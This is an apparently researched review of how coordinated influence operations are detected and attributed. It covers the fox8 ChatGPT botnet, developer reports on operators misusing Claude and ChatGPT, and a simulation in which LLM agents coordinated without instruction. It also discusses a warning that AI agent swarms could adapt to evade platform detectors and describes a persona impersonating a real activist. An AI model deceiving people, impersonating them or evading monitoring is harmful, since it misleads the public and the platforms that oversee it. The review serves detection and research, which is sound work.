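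A search for the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023 produced 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was poor evidence, because 76 accounts in a sample of 100 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. While checking the sample, the researchers noticed that several bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites. One was fox8.news, which had no connection to the real news outlet at fox8.com. All three domains were registered within two days in February 2023 and shared an IP address. The researchers then collected every account in their search results that had linked to any of these sites.

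The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Individually they looked ordinary, with stolen selfies and a mix of posts, replies and reposts. Most were more than seven years old, and only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three sites. Their connections were less natural. Each bot followed about 13 others, with little variation, and a pair of bots was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair of other accounts that had used the phrase.

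Yang and Menczer tried three existing detectors on the botnet:

- **Botometer** missed nearly all the bots.
- **GPTZero**, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave probabilities near zero even to the refusals.
- **OpenAI's own text classifier** did better when it scored tweets one at a time. Averaging the scores for each account gave an F1 of 0.84 on the 1,140 bots and an equal number of human accounts.

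The researchers then applied the third method to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 (41%). The researchers inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. For example, "thank you" and "amen" both scored above the threshold. The earlier test, which used equal numbers of bots and humans, gave little indication that the method would make so many errors.

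Yang and Menczer argue that methods based on coordination could detect the botnet. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A test that searched for shared links would have been biased in the method's favour, because they had selected the accounts by their links. They also expect later operators to filter out refusals or use models that don't refuse, which would remove the clue that started the investigation.

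### What operators have used the models for

By 2025, operators were using language models to run accounts as well as to write for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service with more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. Its operator used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though far fewer may have responded, and none of the personas' content went viral.

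Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine more operations and rates the reach of eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for material confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The table lists these eight.

| Operation | Main uses of Claude | Category and observed reach |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Writing tweets in batches of 50 | 1: no sign of reaching real people |
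| French agency's fake news sites | Writing and slanting articles | 2: little engagement |
| Turkish company's platform for Malaysian elections | Building software to target voters and run about 1,000 X accounts | 2: no sign of a wider audience |
| Iranian opposition network | Impersonating an activist and profiling people in Iran | 2: mainly the group's own media |
| Partisan videos in Bangladesh | Writing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3: several platforms, but no wider audience found |
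| Campaign linked to officials in the UAE | Writing false human rights reports and UN testimony | 3: several platforms, wider effect unconfirmed |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Writing manuals, personas and propaganda | 3: sympathetic channels on several platforms |
| Russian-run media work in the Central African Republic | Writing scripts and assessing staff | 4: daily radio and local news outlets |

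The amount of text an operation produced had little to do with how many people it reached. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 sites and attracted hardly any readers, while the Russian operator in the Central African Republic could reach people through a radio station. In the ninth case, staff and contractors used Claude to prepare material for Russian state outlets such as Sputnik and RT. These outlets already had audiences, so the staff and contractors needed the model only to speed up their work.

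The categories are rough. Anthropic placed the Malaysian platform in Category Two because it found no breakout into real communities, but put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three though it found no wider audience for them either. The scale also measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) likewise separates the quantity and quality of AI-assisted campaigns, which can both increase, from their influence on public opinion, which remains uncertain.

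#### What the French network left behind

The French agency used Claude to rewrite the same stories with opposite political slants for different countries. This would have made a search for copied text less effective, but there was plenty of other evidence of coordination. The operator registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them through a single deployment. Most of the 250 or more X accounts that commented on the sites' material were created in June and July that year.

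On 11 September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The prompts also required the same structure for every article, including three or four internal links. An outsider could have seen the dates, timing and repeated structure without access to Claude.

### False institutions and journalists

Some operators have used language models to support an invented institution instead of a crowd of invented citizens. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting its website, which published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. They told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian speakers.

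The website was less carefully disguised. One article called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI's models had not produced the site's articles, and 34 of the 36 that investigators sampled were copied from elsewhere. The institute listed at least three experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but none had heard of it, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Most of the operation's social media posts received few views, but its Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

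On 8 October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation and an Iranian one, which its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" respectively.

Dark Clark's operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist, but its employees were real and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work was the employees' own research. The deception was mainly about who employed them, so a detector of AI-written text or fake researchers would have found little.

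The operation also spread fabrications. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a fake audio clip in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the operation in Category Five, partly because of such denials and fact-checks. Most operations OpenAI had tracked were in Category One or Two.

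The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Almost 100 of these articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI put the operation in Category Four, although many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. The operators showed they could get past editors, but there is much less evidence that they reached many readers.

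Much of this reach can't be credited to ChatGPT. The Russian operators seem to have used it mostly to write reports for their superiors, though they also used it to create fake leaked documents, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). NPR adds that campaigns placing stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts. Detectors that compare social media accounts would detect the campaigns that placed stories only when someone shared the articles.

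### A simulated campaign

In all these operations, people set the goals and usually supervised the work. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, examined whether accounts run by language models would coordinate without human direction. They built a small imitation of Twitter with 50 agents, each with a persona and a memory of its past actions. Ten agents belonged to an operation that promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 represented ordinary users, half agreeing with the operation's views and half opposing them.

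At each step, every agent saw recommended posts and chose whether to post, comment, repost or follow someone. The researchers ran 50 steps, three times over, in each of three conditions:

- **Common goal:** the operation's agents knew the goal but not which other agents shared it.
- **Known teammates:** they also knew who their teammates were.
- **Joint planning:** every five steps they reviewed their results and proposed tactics. A separate agent combined the proposals into a shared plan.

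Nobody told the agents how to coordinate. The researchers compared posts by meaning, and compared reposts using the same rarity-weighted cosine similarity that outside investigators use to build co-action networks.

| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operation's reposts that went to its own members | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
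| Density of interactions within the operation | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per operation post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Agents that were not told who their teammates were still directed 82% of their reposts to one another, compared with about 18% if they had picked among the other 49 agents at random. Telling agents who their teammates were brought most of the remaining increase in density, and planning added little. Planning did help to spread the message. The hashtag appeared in 54% of original posts when the agents planned together and 42% when they were given only the goal. However, the operation's audience did not become more diverse.

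The small differences between conditions are uncertain because each condition was run only three times. Orlando and colleagues report some of these differences as highly significant, but their tests compare many pairs of posts or agents from the same few runs, and those pairs are not independent. The gap between the operation's agents and the ordinary agents is much larger and more convincing.

The simulation shows that language models can produce familiar signs of coordination without anyone scripting them. It can't show how many real people such a campaign would reach, because the ordinary users were also language models. It also doesn't show whether a detector could pick out ten such accounts among millions. The operation's agents were trying to spread a hashtag and had no detector to avoid. The ordinary agents included the candidate's opponents, but a group of sincere supporters might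 also post similar things and repost one another.

### Would swarms of agents defeat detection?

In *Science* in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warned of malicious "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal and adapt to people's responses. Human operators leave evidence partly because they are few and have routines, such as reusing text to save effort and taking lunch breaks. Agents could write something new every time, post at any hour and learn which behaviour gets accounts removed. Detectors that look for copied posts or activity during Moscow office hours would then miss them.

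An Iranian opposition network described in Anthropic's 2026 report used a shared agent platform with long-term memory files, which let an agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. One operator had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate his style and talk to his contacts as him. All the influence operations in the report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so they don't show what its most capable models could do.

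The main reply is that accounts can't behave entirely independently and still work towards a shared purpose. An operator can make the connection between any two accounts very weak, but this has a disadvantage.

Suppose that 10,000 posts about an election appear in a week, and that each of an operation's 100 accounts replies to five of them. Two ordinary users who each reply to five posts at random will share 5 × 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0025 posts on average. If the operation's accounts choose from only 20 posts, two accounts will share an average of 5 × 5 ÷ 20 = 1.25, which is easy to notice. If they choose from 1,000 posts, the average falls to 0.025, so nearly all pairs share none.

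Even then, the 4,950 pairs formed by the 100 accounts would share about 124 targets in total, ten times the 12 expected by chance. Spreading the replies out also loses the operator much of their effect. The 500 replies would have put 25 under each of the 20 posts, enough to look like a crowd, but across 1,000 posts they average only one for every two posts.

The trade-off is real, but it helps detection less than this reply suggests. The excess is obvious once someone has picked out the 100 accounts, but much harder to find among a million others. Real users also cluster around popular posts, and people with the same politics choose similar targets. An operator also loses less by spreading out if the aim is to nudge many conversations rather than fake a crowd in one.

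The simulation supports the reply, since agents that shared only a goal still reposted more of the same material than ordinary agents did. The Iranian opposition network also supports it, because the same playbook appeared in every workspace even though the operators shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordinating. But Anthropic could see that playbook, while an outsider would have had to infer it from the posts.

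Neither case tests a detector against agents that are trying to avoid it, and neither does fox8, whose bots apparently followed fixed probabilities and used ChatGPT only to generate text. A fair test would let the agents learn from each removal and would include real supporters of the same cause among the accounts the detector has to classify. Schroeder and colleagues' warning is mainly about present detection methods, since they also call for platforms to monitor continuously for swarms.

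### Prompts as evidence

An operator who uses a commercial language model gives the model's developer information that social media companies never see. The operator may plan the campaign, invent the personas and draft the posts in the same account, and the developer can sometimes stop part of this work before it becomes public.

Prompts can also be unusually direct evidence of deception. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The Kenyan operator told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. Outside investigators usually have to infer an intent to deceive from stolen photographs or implausible profiles.

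Operators have also revealed much about their organisations. Dark Clark's operators discussed wages, hiring and dismissals with ChatGPT. These conversations suggested that they controlled the Social Research Center rather than just watching it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to polish work reports and write code for logging in to several social media platforms. In one of two related campaigns from China, OpenAI found prompts asking for images that criticised US tariffs and showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

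The operators' accounts of their success are less trustworthy because operators, like Doppelganger's contractors, may exaggerate to please whoever pays them. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures. Both companies therefore looked for the material elsewhere before judging its reach, because they can't see what happens to it after it leaves their services.

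A single prompt may also be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that translating a text, changing some code or building a website could be part of an operation or innocent. Investigators need to see the wider pattern, but an operator can spread the work across several companies' tools so that no company sees the whole operation, as also happens when networks move between platforms. The Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) tried to use other companies' tools to make its videos. If an operator runs an open model on private computers, the model's developer has no prompts to examine.

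Sharing information helps companies find these operations. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and the one in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. But the published cases can't show how common such operations are, because they include only operators who used these companies' models and got caught. Outsiders also can't check the companies' conclusions, because they can't read the prompts.

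### Language models as analysts' tools

The basic co-action method ends with a person reading each group's posts to work out what the group is doing. With hundreds of groups, this can take longer than finding them. A language model can summarise and translate each group's posts and suggest which groups to examine first.

Anthropic uses this approach on conversations with Claude. Classifiers check requests and responses for signs of harm. A system called Clio summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so investigators can spot patterns without reading every conversation. Another technique, hierarchical summarisation, summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. This can reveal an operation whose requests look harmless individually. Anthropic says these tools helped it find and investigate the service with more than 100 personas, but it does not report their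 precision or recall.

A fluent summary can also make a weak case sound strong. If an investigator asks a model to explain why 200 accounts are coordinated, it may give a plausible explanation even if the accounts belong to 200 sincere activists. Investigators are safer asking for the specific posts, dates and links that connect the accounts and checking them against the originals, and also asking for any innocent explanation. The model's summary can help them decide which group to examine, but it is not additional evidence of coordination.

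Governments can use the same tools to find their critics. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an Iranian unit that used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A commercial vendor used Claude to build a platform that mapped the locations of social media users in Iran and the Gulf and sorted them into demographic groups, whether or not they were part of an operation.

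## Naming the operator, and who can see the evidence, 2017 to 2026

A headline about "Russian bots" combines three conclusions: the operators work in Russia, a particular organisation employs them, and the Russian government directs that organisation. An investigator can be right about one and wrong about another, and evidence that accounts act together may not support any of them.

| Conclusion | Evidence that supports it | What can mislead an investigator |
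|---|---|---|
| The operators work in a certain country | IP addresses, app store records, working hours, language mistakes | VPNs, staff hired abroad, clues planted to implicate someone else |
| A certain organisation runs the accounts | Domain registrations, payments, internal messages, prompts held by AI companies | Suppliers that serve several operators, contractors with several clients |
| A government directs the organisation | Orders, budgets, approval by officials | Sincere imitators, contractors acting on their own initiative |

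Doubts accumulate from one conclusion to the next. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that some accounts act together. If they do, she is 90% sure of the country; if that is right, 80% sure of the company; and if that is right too, 70% sure that the government ordered the work. Her confidence in all four conclusions together is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 48%. A ministry's contract for those accounts would settle nearly everything at once, but people outside government rarely see one.

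### From a group of accounts to a government

Platforms are usually best placed to identify an operator's country because they hold login records. A VPN can hide the operator's real address, as it did for the Scottish personas, but X's data still connected those accounts to Iran's app store.

Names and language are weaker evidence because anyone can imitate them. During the 2017 Senate race in Alabama, Democratic operatives planted the idea that Russian bots were following the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, according to an internal report on the project that The New York Times obtained in 2018. Years of login records or a company's payroll are much harder to fake than a Russian account name, so investigators should give more weight to evidence that the operators did not expect anyone to see.

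Even good login records may show only which country a network operates from. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, draws on her years at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which examined networks that platforms had removed. She writes that Twitter's private signals could make it confident that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

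To name an organisation, investigators look for resources that only it controls. An analyst told VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, that researchers distinguish pro-Russian campaigns such as Doppelganger and Operation Overload by how each behaves. The analyst also suspects that the campaigns are organisationally related, because they use similar infrastructure. This suspicion is reasonable, but unconnected operators can also rent servers or buy fake accounts from the same supplier.

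Contractors make it harder to identify the government behind an operation. The companies that ran Doppelganger worked for a client, and a contractor can have several clients. A government's interest in a message also doesn't show that it ordered anyone to spread it. People who distrust NATO may share a Russian broadcaster's videos every day without any encouragement.

EBU Spotlight's *Unmasking the operators*, a guide for journalists, says that technical data is not enough by itself and calls for corroboration from at least two independent sources or methods. The advice is sound, but the two checks it suggests are searching for reused profile photographs and comparing account creation dates. These can help show that accounts are fake or that someone set them up together, but would not identify the troll farm or political consultancy that the guide is meant to help expose.

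### The European Union's four levels

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, classifies "channels" on a scale that separates proven connections to a state from apparent sympathy with it. Channels include websites and blogs as well as social media accounts. The EEAS (2026) applied the scale to the roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most often in the incidents it recorded during 2025.

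| Level | Connection with the state | Share of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Official state channel | The state speaks through it openly | 2.5% |
| State-controlled outlet | The state controls it openly | 7% |
| State-linked channel | A connection exists, but the channel does not disclose it | 4.5% |
| State-aligned channel | Investigators have no direct link, but the channel acts in line with the state | 86% |

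The EEAS calls state-linked and state-aligned channels covert, but for the state-aligned ones this goes beyond the evidence. Some may be well-hidden sockpuppets, but the category could also include a blogger who repeats Russian claims under his own name and hides nothing.

The service is more cautious about incidents. Of the 540 it recorded in 2025, it attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, although they showed signs of coordination with channels it had linked to one of the two countries.

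An "information manipulation set" is a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that investigators presume to come from the same actor, who may be unknown. Grouping activity this way lets them connect a new incident to earlier ones and warn others about the pattern without guessing which government, if any, is responsible.

The percentages don't measure how much of the world's manipulation is Russian or Chinese. The EEAS acknowledges that it does not cover every region or language and that its choice of what to monitor affects the results.

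### The RT bot farm

On 9 July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts on X. It attributed the accounts to people at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and to an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service. Few public attributions are this specific, and this one relied on legal powers that outside researchers don't have.

The operators obtained two domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com, from an American provider and used them to run private email servers. Controlling the domains let them create as many email addresses as they liked. Their software invented people, many of them supposedly American, and used these addresses to register an X account for each. According to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*, warrants from a court in Arizona tied all 968 accounts to the two domains.

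A private email domain links accounts much more strongly than a busy IP address or a popular app, because strangers don't normally have access to it. Even so, the owner of such a domain could register accounts and sell them to several customers. The Justice Department therefore needed evidence about people as well as servers, and its affidavits describe how the project developed:

- **The idea:** in early 2022 RT's leadership wanted ways to distribute information beyond television. RT's deputy editor-in-chief, whom the affidavits call Individual A, led the development of the software. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* describes the bot farm as a senior employee's own proposal, which RT's executives accepted.
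- **The purchases:** in April 2022 a second person began buying infrastructure, while hiding their identity and the fact that they were in Russia.
- **The government:** in early 2023 an FSB officer created a private intelligence organisation with the approval and financial support of Russia's Presidential Administration. Its members included RT employees, and the officer, Individual A and others had access to the bot farm.

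Without evidence of the FSB officer's role and the Kremlin's money, the case would have shown only that staff at a state broadcaster ran fake accounts, perhaps without telling anyone in government. The word "directed" is also harder to justify because, on this account, the idea began inside RT and the security service became involved about a year later.

In this case, investigators used affidavits, which are sworn statements, to persuade a judge to issue warrants. Investigators are more accountable for what they swear to than for what they say in an anonymous briefing. But a judge needs only probable cause to issue a warrant, and the accused cannot reply beforehand, so the evidence did not have to meet the standard of a criminal trial.

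The department argued that the FSB's use of American domains broke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law, and that paying for them broke money laundering laws, so its legal case did not depend on the false personas. These powers work only when an operator relies on a company that an American court can compel. X had already suspended a significant number of the accounts and voluntarily suspended the rest. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a technical description of the software, which gave other platforms and researchers signs to look for.

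The department's announcement quotes several of the posts, including a video of Vladimir Putin discussing Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania posted by a supposed Minneapolis resident, but gives no figures for how many people saw them. The evidence about who ran the accounts is unusually detailed, but it does not show that the accounts influenced anyone.

### Attribution by silence

After the drone strikes on Yandex's data centres in October 2026, social media users tried to identify Russian-run accounts by a single public signal, whether they had supposedly gone silent. Six of the most popular posts about this had 6.3 million views in total.

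Graphika found no unusual drop in posting around the AfD, and traced how the claim had grown. The web crawler chart came from Cloudflare Radar, a public dashboard of internet traffic, and correctly showed that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. Someone then placed the logo of the British party Reform UK beside the chart and said the party's traffic had collapsed. The chart contained no data about the party, but that version had 674,000 views.

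Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a different chart, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%. The chart didn't identify a platform or source, and he wrote that the fall would be telling if confirmed. The next day the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated his claim and reported in its headline that pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity had collapsed.

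Graphika counted active accounts as well as posts, because a few busy supporters could have kept the number of posts up even if many quieter accounts had disappeared. The AfD communities had 1,022 active accounts on 11 October, compared with 1,037 a week earlier. None of the communities named in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities, where many ordinary people presumably use Yandex.

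This is good evidence against the supposed collapse, but it can't rule out Russian-run accounts in the communities, because a Russian operator doesn't have to use Yandex's servers. RT's bot farm, for example, used domains from an American provider.

The silence of supposedly British accounts during Iran's 2025 blackout was more informative, because those accounts did stop posting. The 16-day gap suggested that the operators were in Iran, but it didn't show who gave them orders, since a private company in Tehran would also have lost its connection. The Forward's *When Iran's internet went down during its war with Israel* reports that analysts called the gap direct evidence of state-sponsored interference, but that claim is too strong.

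### Showing readers where an account is run

In November 2025 X began showing the public some of the location evidence that platforms had usually kept private. Its "About this account" feature gives the country or region where an account appears to operate, based on its IP addresses. It also shows how often the username has changed and warns if a VPN may have distorted the location.

In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied 8,200 accounts whose profiles claimed a location in the United States and mentioned American politics. X located half of them in the United States and half elsewhere. The researchers followed both groups from seven weeks before the location transparency change to fourteen weeks after it, and collected 1.3 million original posts and 3.6 million replies.

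The researchers measured how much further activity fell among the mismatched accounts than among the matched ones, because a quiet month in politics could also have reduced activity after the new feature was introduced. For example, if matched accounts went from 100 posts a week to 90 and mismatched accounts from 100 to 78.2, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 1 − 78.2/90, or 13.1%. The study's actual estimate was also 13.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.2% to 15.0%.

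The fall was 29.2% among accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4% among those in Asia. In Europe it was 1.0%, which could be due to chance. Chuai and colleagues argue that an American is more likely to have moved to Europe than to Africa or Asia, so the larger falls probably came from people who had been misrepresenting where they were. Their argument is plausible but indirect, since they had no independent evidence of anyone's intentions.

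#### Fraud as well as politics

Before the change, mismatched accounts had posted more scams, cryptocurrency promotion and misleading material than matched accounts, but did not lean further left or right. Afterwards, activity fell by 25.7% among mismatched accounts that had posted a lot about cryptocurrency and by 13.0% among those that had posted little. Chuai and colleagues conclude that the accounts the feature restrained look at least as much like cross-border fraud as foreign political influence.

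Politics may still have played a part. Activity fell by 21.2% among mismatched accounts that had posted a lot of right-leaning material, compared with 12.2% among those that had posted less. Someone selling a fake investment can also use political posts to attract an audience, so an account may belong in both categories.

The most common locations were Nigeria, Canada, the United Kingdom, "Africa" and India. X labelled only one account as being in Russia. Russian operators may have been rare in this sample, but VPNs could have hidden some, and users can choose to display a region instead of a country. The feature is therefore better at exposing people who didn't expect X to reveal their location than operators who were already hiding it.

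The average number of reposts and replies per post did not change measurably, perhaps because X shows the location on an account's profile, which many readers never open. The feature seems to have worked mainly by discouraging the people who ran the accounts.

Chuai and colleagues also report that the mismatched accounts sent 10.3% fewer replies to users in the United States, while the 5.2% fall in replies to users elsewhere was not statistically significant. They see this as a retreat from the audience the accounts had deceived. But the study included far fewer recipients outside the United States, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

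#### What a mismatch can't establish

Some mismatches are innocent, since people travel, move abroad, share company accounts or use a VPN for privacy. The study's "foreign" group included 41 accounts in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, because X labels those territories separately from the United States. Excluding them made little difference to the results, but if X suspended accounts for a mismatch, these users would be wrongly suspended. Chuai and colleagues recommend treating a mismatch as a reason to look more closely at an account, and letting users challenge a wrong location.

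When the researchers checked later, X had suspended 125 of the mismatched accounts and 14 of the matched ones. They couldn't tell whether the new feature had contributed, because X does not provide suspension dates. The study also judged accounts one at a time, so it can't show which ones shared an operator.

### Twitter's releases and independent review

Twitter's public archive of removed accounts, which opened in 2018, let outsiders check the company's conclusions as well as test detectors. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. DiResta explains that the platforms decided what to remove, and her team then examined whom the accounts had impersonated, how they had coordinated and whether anyone had paid attention. The team could also look for the same operators on other platforms. Its findings supported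 the company's attribution in some cases but not others.

On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave a group of approved researchers six datasets from networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Twitter had linked three to China and three to Iran. Six days later, the Stanford team and DFRLab published an analysis that also discussed the limits of Twitter's attribution. They had found activity by a few Iranian accounts on Reddit, which Twitter's own data could not have covered.

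The six networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them, or 84%, received no likes. Real Americans overwhelmingly dominated the conversations the networks were trying to enter. DiResta says her team constantly emphasised that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. A count of removed accounts or tweets measures an operator's effort, so judging impact also requires data on how people responded.

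Likes are only a rough measure of effect. A tweet with no likes may still have had readers, and an operator can use some of its accounts to like posts from its other accounts. Totals also don't show rare successes, such as the one tweet in the six datasets that had 31,303 engagements.

Likes also do not measure harm to a particular person, since a threat can succeed even if only one person reads it. Linvill told Tang that there was "no chance" of Spamouflage swaying a real political conversation. He thinks it has been more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts frequently attack and harass members of the Chinese diaspora.

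### How outsiders lost access

Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after it released the midterm datasets. Outside researchers kept finding suspicious accounts, but cooperation with the company declined. In early 2024 a Stanford team found X accounts belonging to a Chinese network that Meta had already exposed, according to Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*. Twelve of the accounts had posted the same complaint about President Biden's tariff policy, which drew little engagement. The Press Herald reported that another account, allegedly run by China's Ministry of Public Security, was still on X ten months after US prosecutors had acted. DiResta told the newspaper that collaboration between researchers and platform staff seemed to have "ground to a halt".

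Researchers were also losing the tools they used to collect their own data. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its API, which had supplied the posts for most co-action studies, and the data it still sells no longer includes the name of the app used to publish each post. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which had let journalists and academics see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Only academic and non-profit researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, so most newsrooms are excluded.

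Uneven access distorts the picture of where operations take place. In the EEAS's 2025 data, 88% of the recorded material came from X. The service attributes this partly to networks of fake accounts on X, but also to X's data being easier to obtain than other platforms' data, despite the restrictions. An operation of the same size on a more closed platform could leave hardly any trace in such a report. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies the trade in fake engagement, also complains that uneven transparency prevents independent assessment of how well different platforms resist manipulation.

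#### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

Researchers can also request private data, which could in principle include some of the technical records needed for attribution. They must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland's. If the regulator approves the researchers and their project, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if the platform doesn't have the data, or if sharing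 it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

These rights are valuable but do not fully suit investigations of influence operations. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of a network aimed only at American voters might not qualify. An application can take longer than the operation itself, which may last only a few days. The law also does not require platforms to publish posts from accounts they have suspended, which Twitter once did voluntarily.

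### X's takedowns in 2026

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. DiResta calls it the company's first public takedown in years. According to X, 200 of the accounts had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" over AI and energy in the United States. They posted that data centres were straining the electricity grid and raising people's bills.

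News coverage claimed more than X's statement supported. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) presented 200 suspected accounts, a thousandth of the bot farm, as a cause of national anger. Independent researchers had already looked for a coordinated Chinese effort of this kind and found little, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

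X did not name the accounts or their operators. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported the claim under a headline that described the posts as going out "to thousands of followers". Linvill could check the claim only because X had included a few screenshots and Clemson University keeps its own copies of posts from suspended accounts. One screenshot contained an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", which refers to a market for future electricity supply.

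A search for the hashtag returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, and none had received any engagement. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he thinks X probably suspended them before they could gain a following. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. He couldn't check the rest of the 200 this way, or the other 199,800 accounts, but he found no evidence that the accounts had turned Americans against data centres.

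The evidence for a Chinese connection was stronger than the evidence for influence. Linvill recognised some of the posts from a report OpenAI had published in June. It described people who wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to get around restrictions on mainland China. This suggests the operators were in China or had close ties to it, but does not establish who employed them. TNW quotes the propaganda researcher Samuel Woolley as saying that every report he has seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with an interest in building them. Musk, who owns X, has AI businesses that depend on data centres. That is a good reason to let outsiders examine the accounts, though it doesn't make X's claim false.

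X's announcement of 14 October, three weeks before the midterm elections, was broader and even harder to check, because the company did not say how many of the 13,000 suspended accounts it had linked to Iran, China or Russia. Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, reports that X found the accounts through "proactive sweeps and investigations" and that they targeted politicians "across the political spectrum". In 2021, by contrast, Twitter gave a separate figure of 238 for accounts it believed operated from Iran.

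A total of 13,000 could include thousands of spam accounts that nobody read and a few dozen personas with real followers. To tell them apart, outsiders would need at least a list of the accounts, their posts and the response to each post. They would also need to know whether X had traced the accounts to a country, an organisation or a government, and what kind of evidence it had for each step. X could describe much of that evidence without publishing anyone's IP address, as the Justice Department did when it explained the role of two email domains in its case against the RT bot farm.

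## Telling coordination from coincidence, 2020 to 2026

A program that looks for accounts acting alike will also find fans, protesters and newsrooms. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit worked together to push up the price of GameStop shares. Mannocci and colleagues count this as coordination, although the investors had no central organiser.

*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) found some coordination in every Twitter community it studied, and the most among small groups of activists and political antagonists. In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), which also studied Twitter during that election, one of the larger communities consisted of tactical voters opposed to the Conservatives. One of two small groups of protesters had the lowest average coordination of any community, and the other had much more.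 An investigator therefore can't tell from the level of coordination whether people are sincere.

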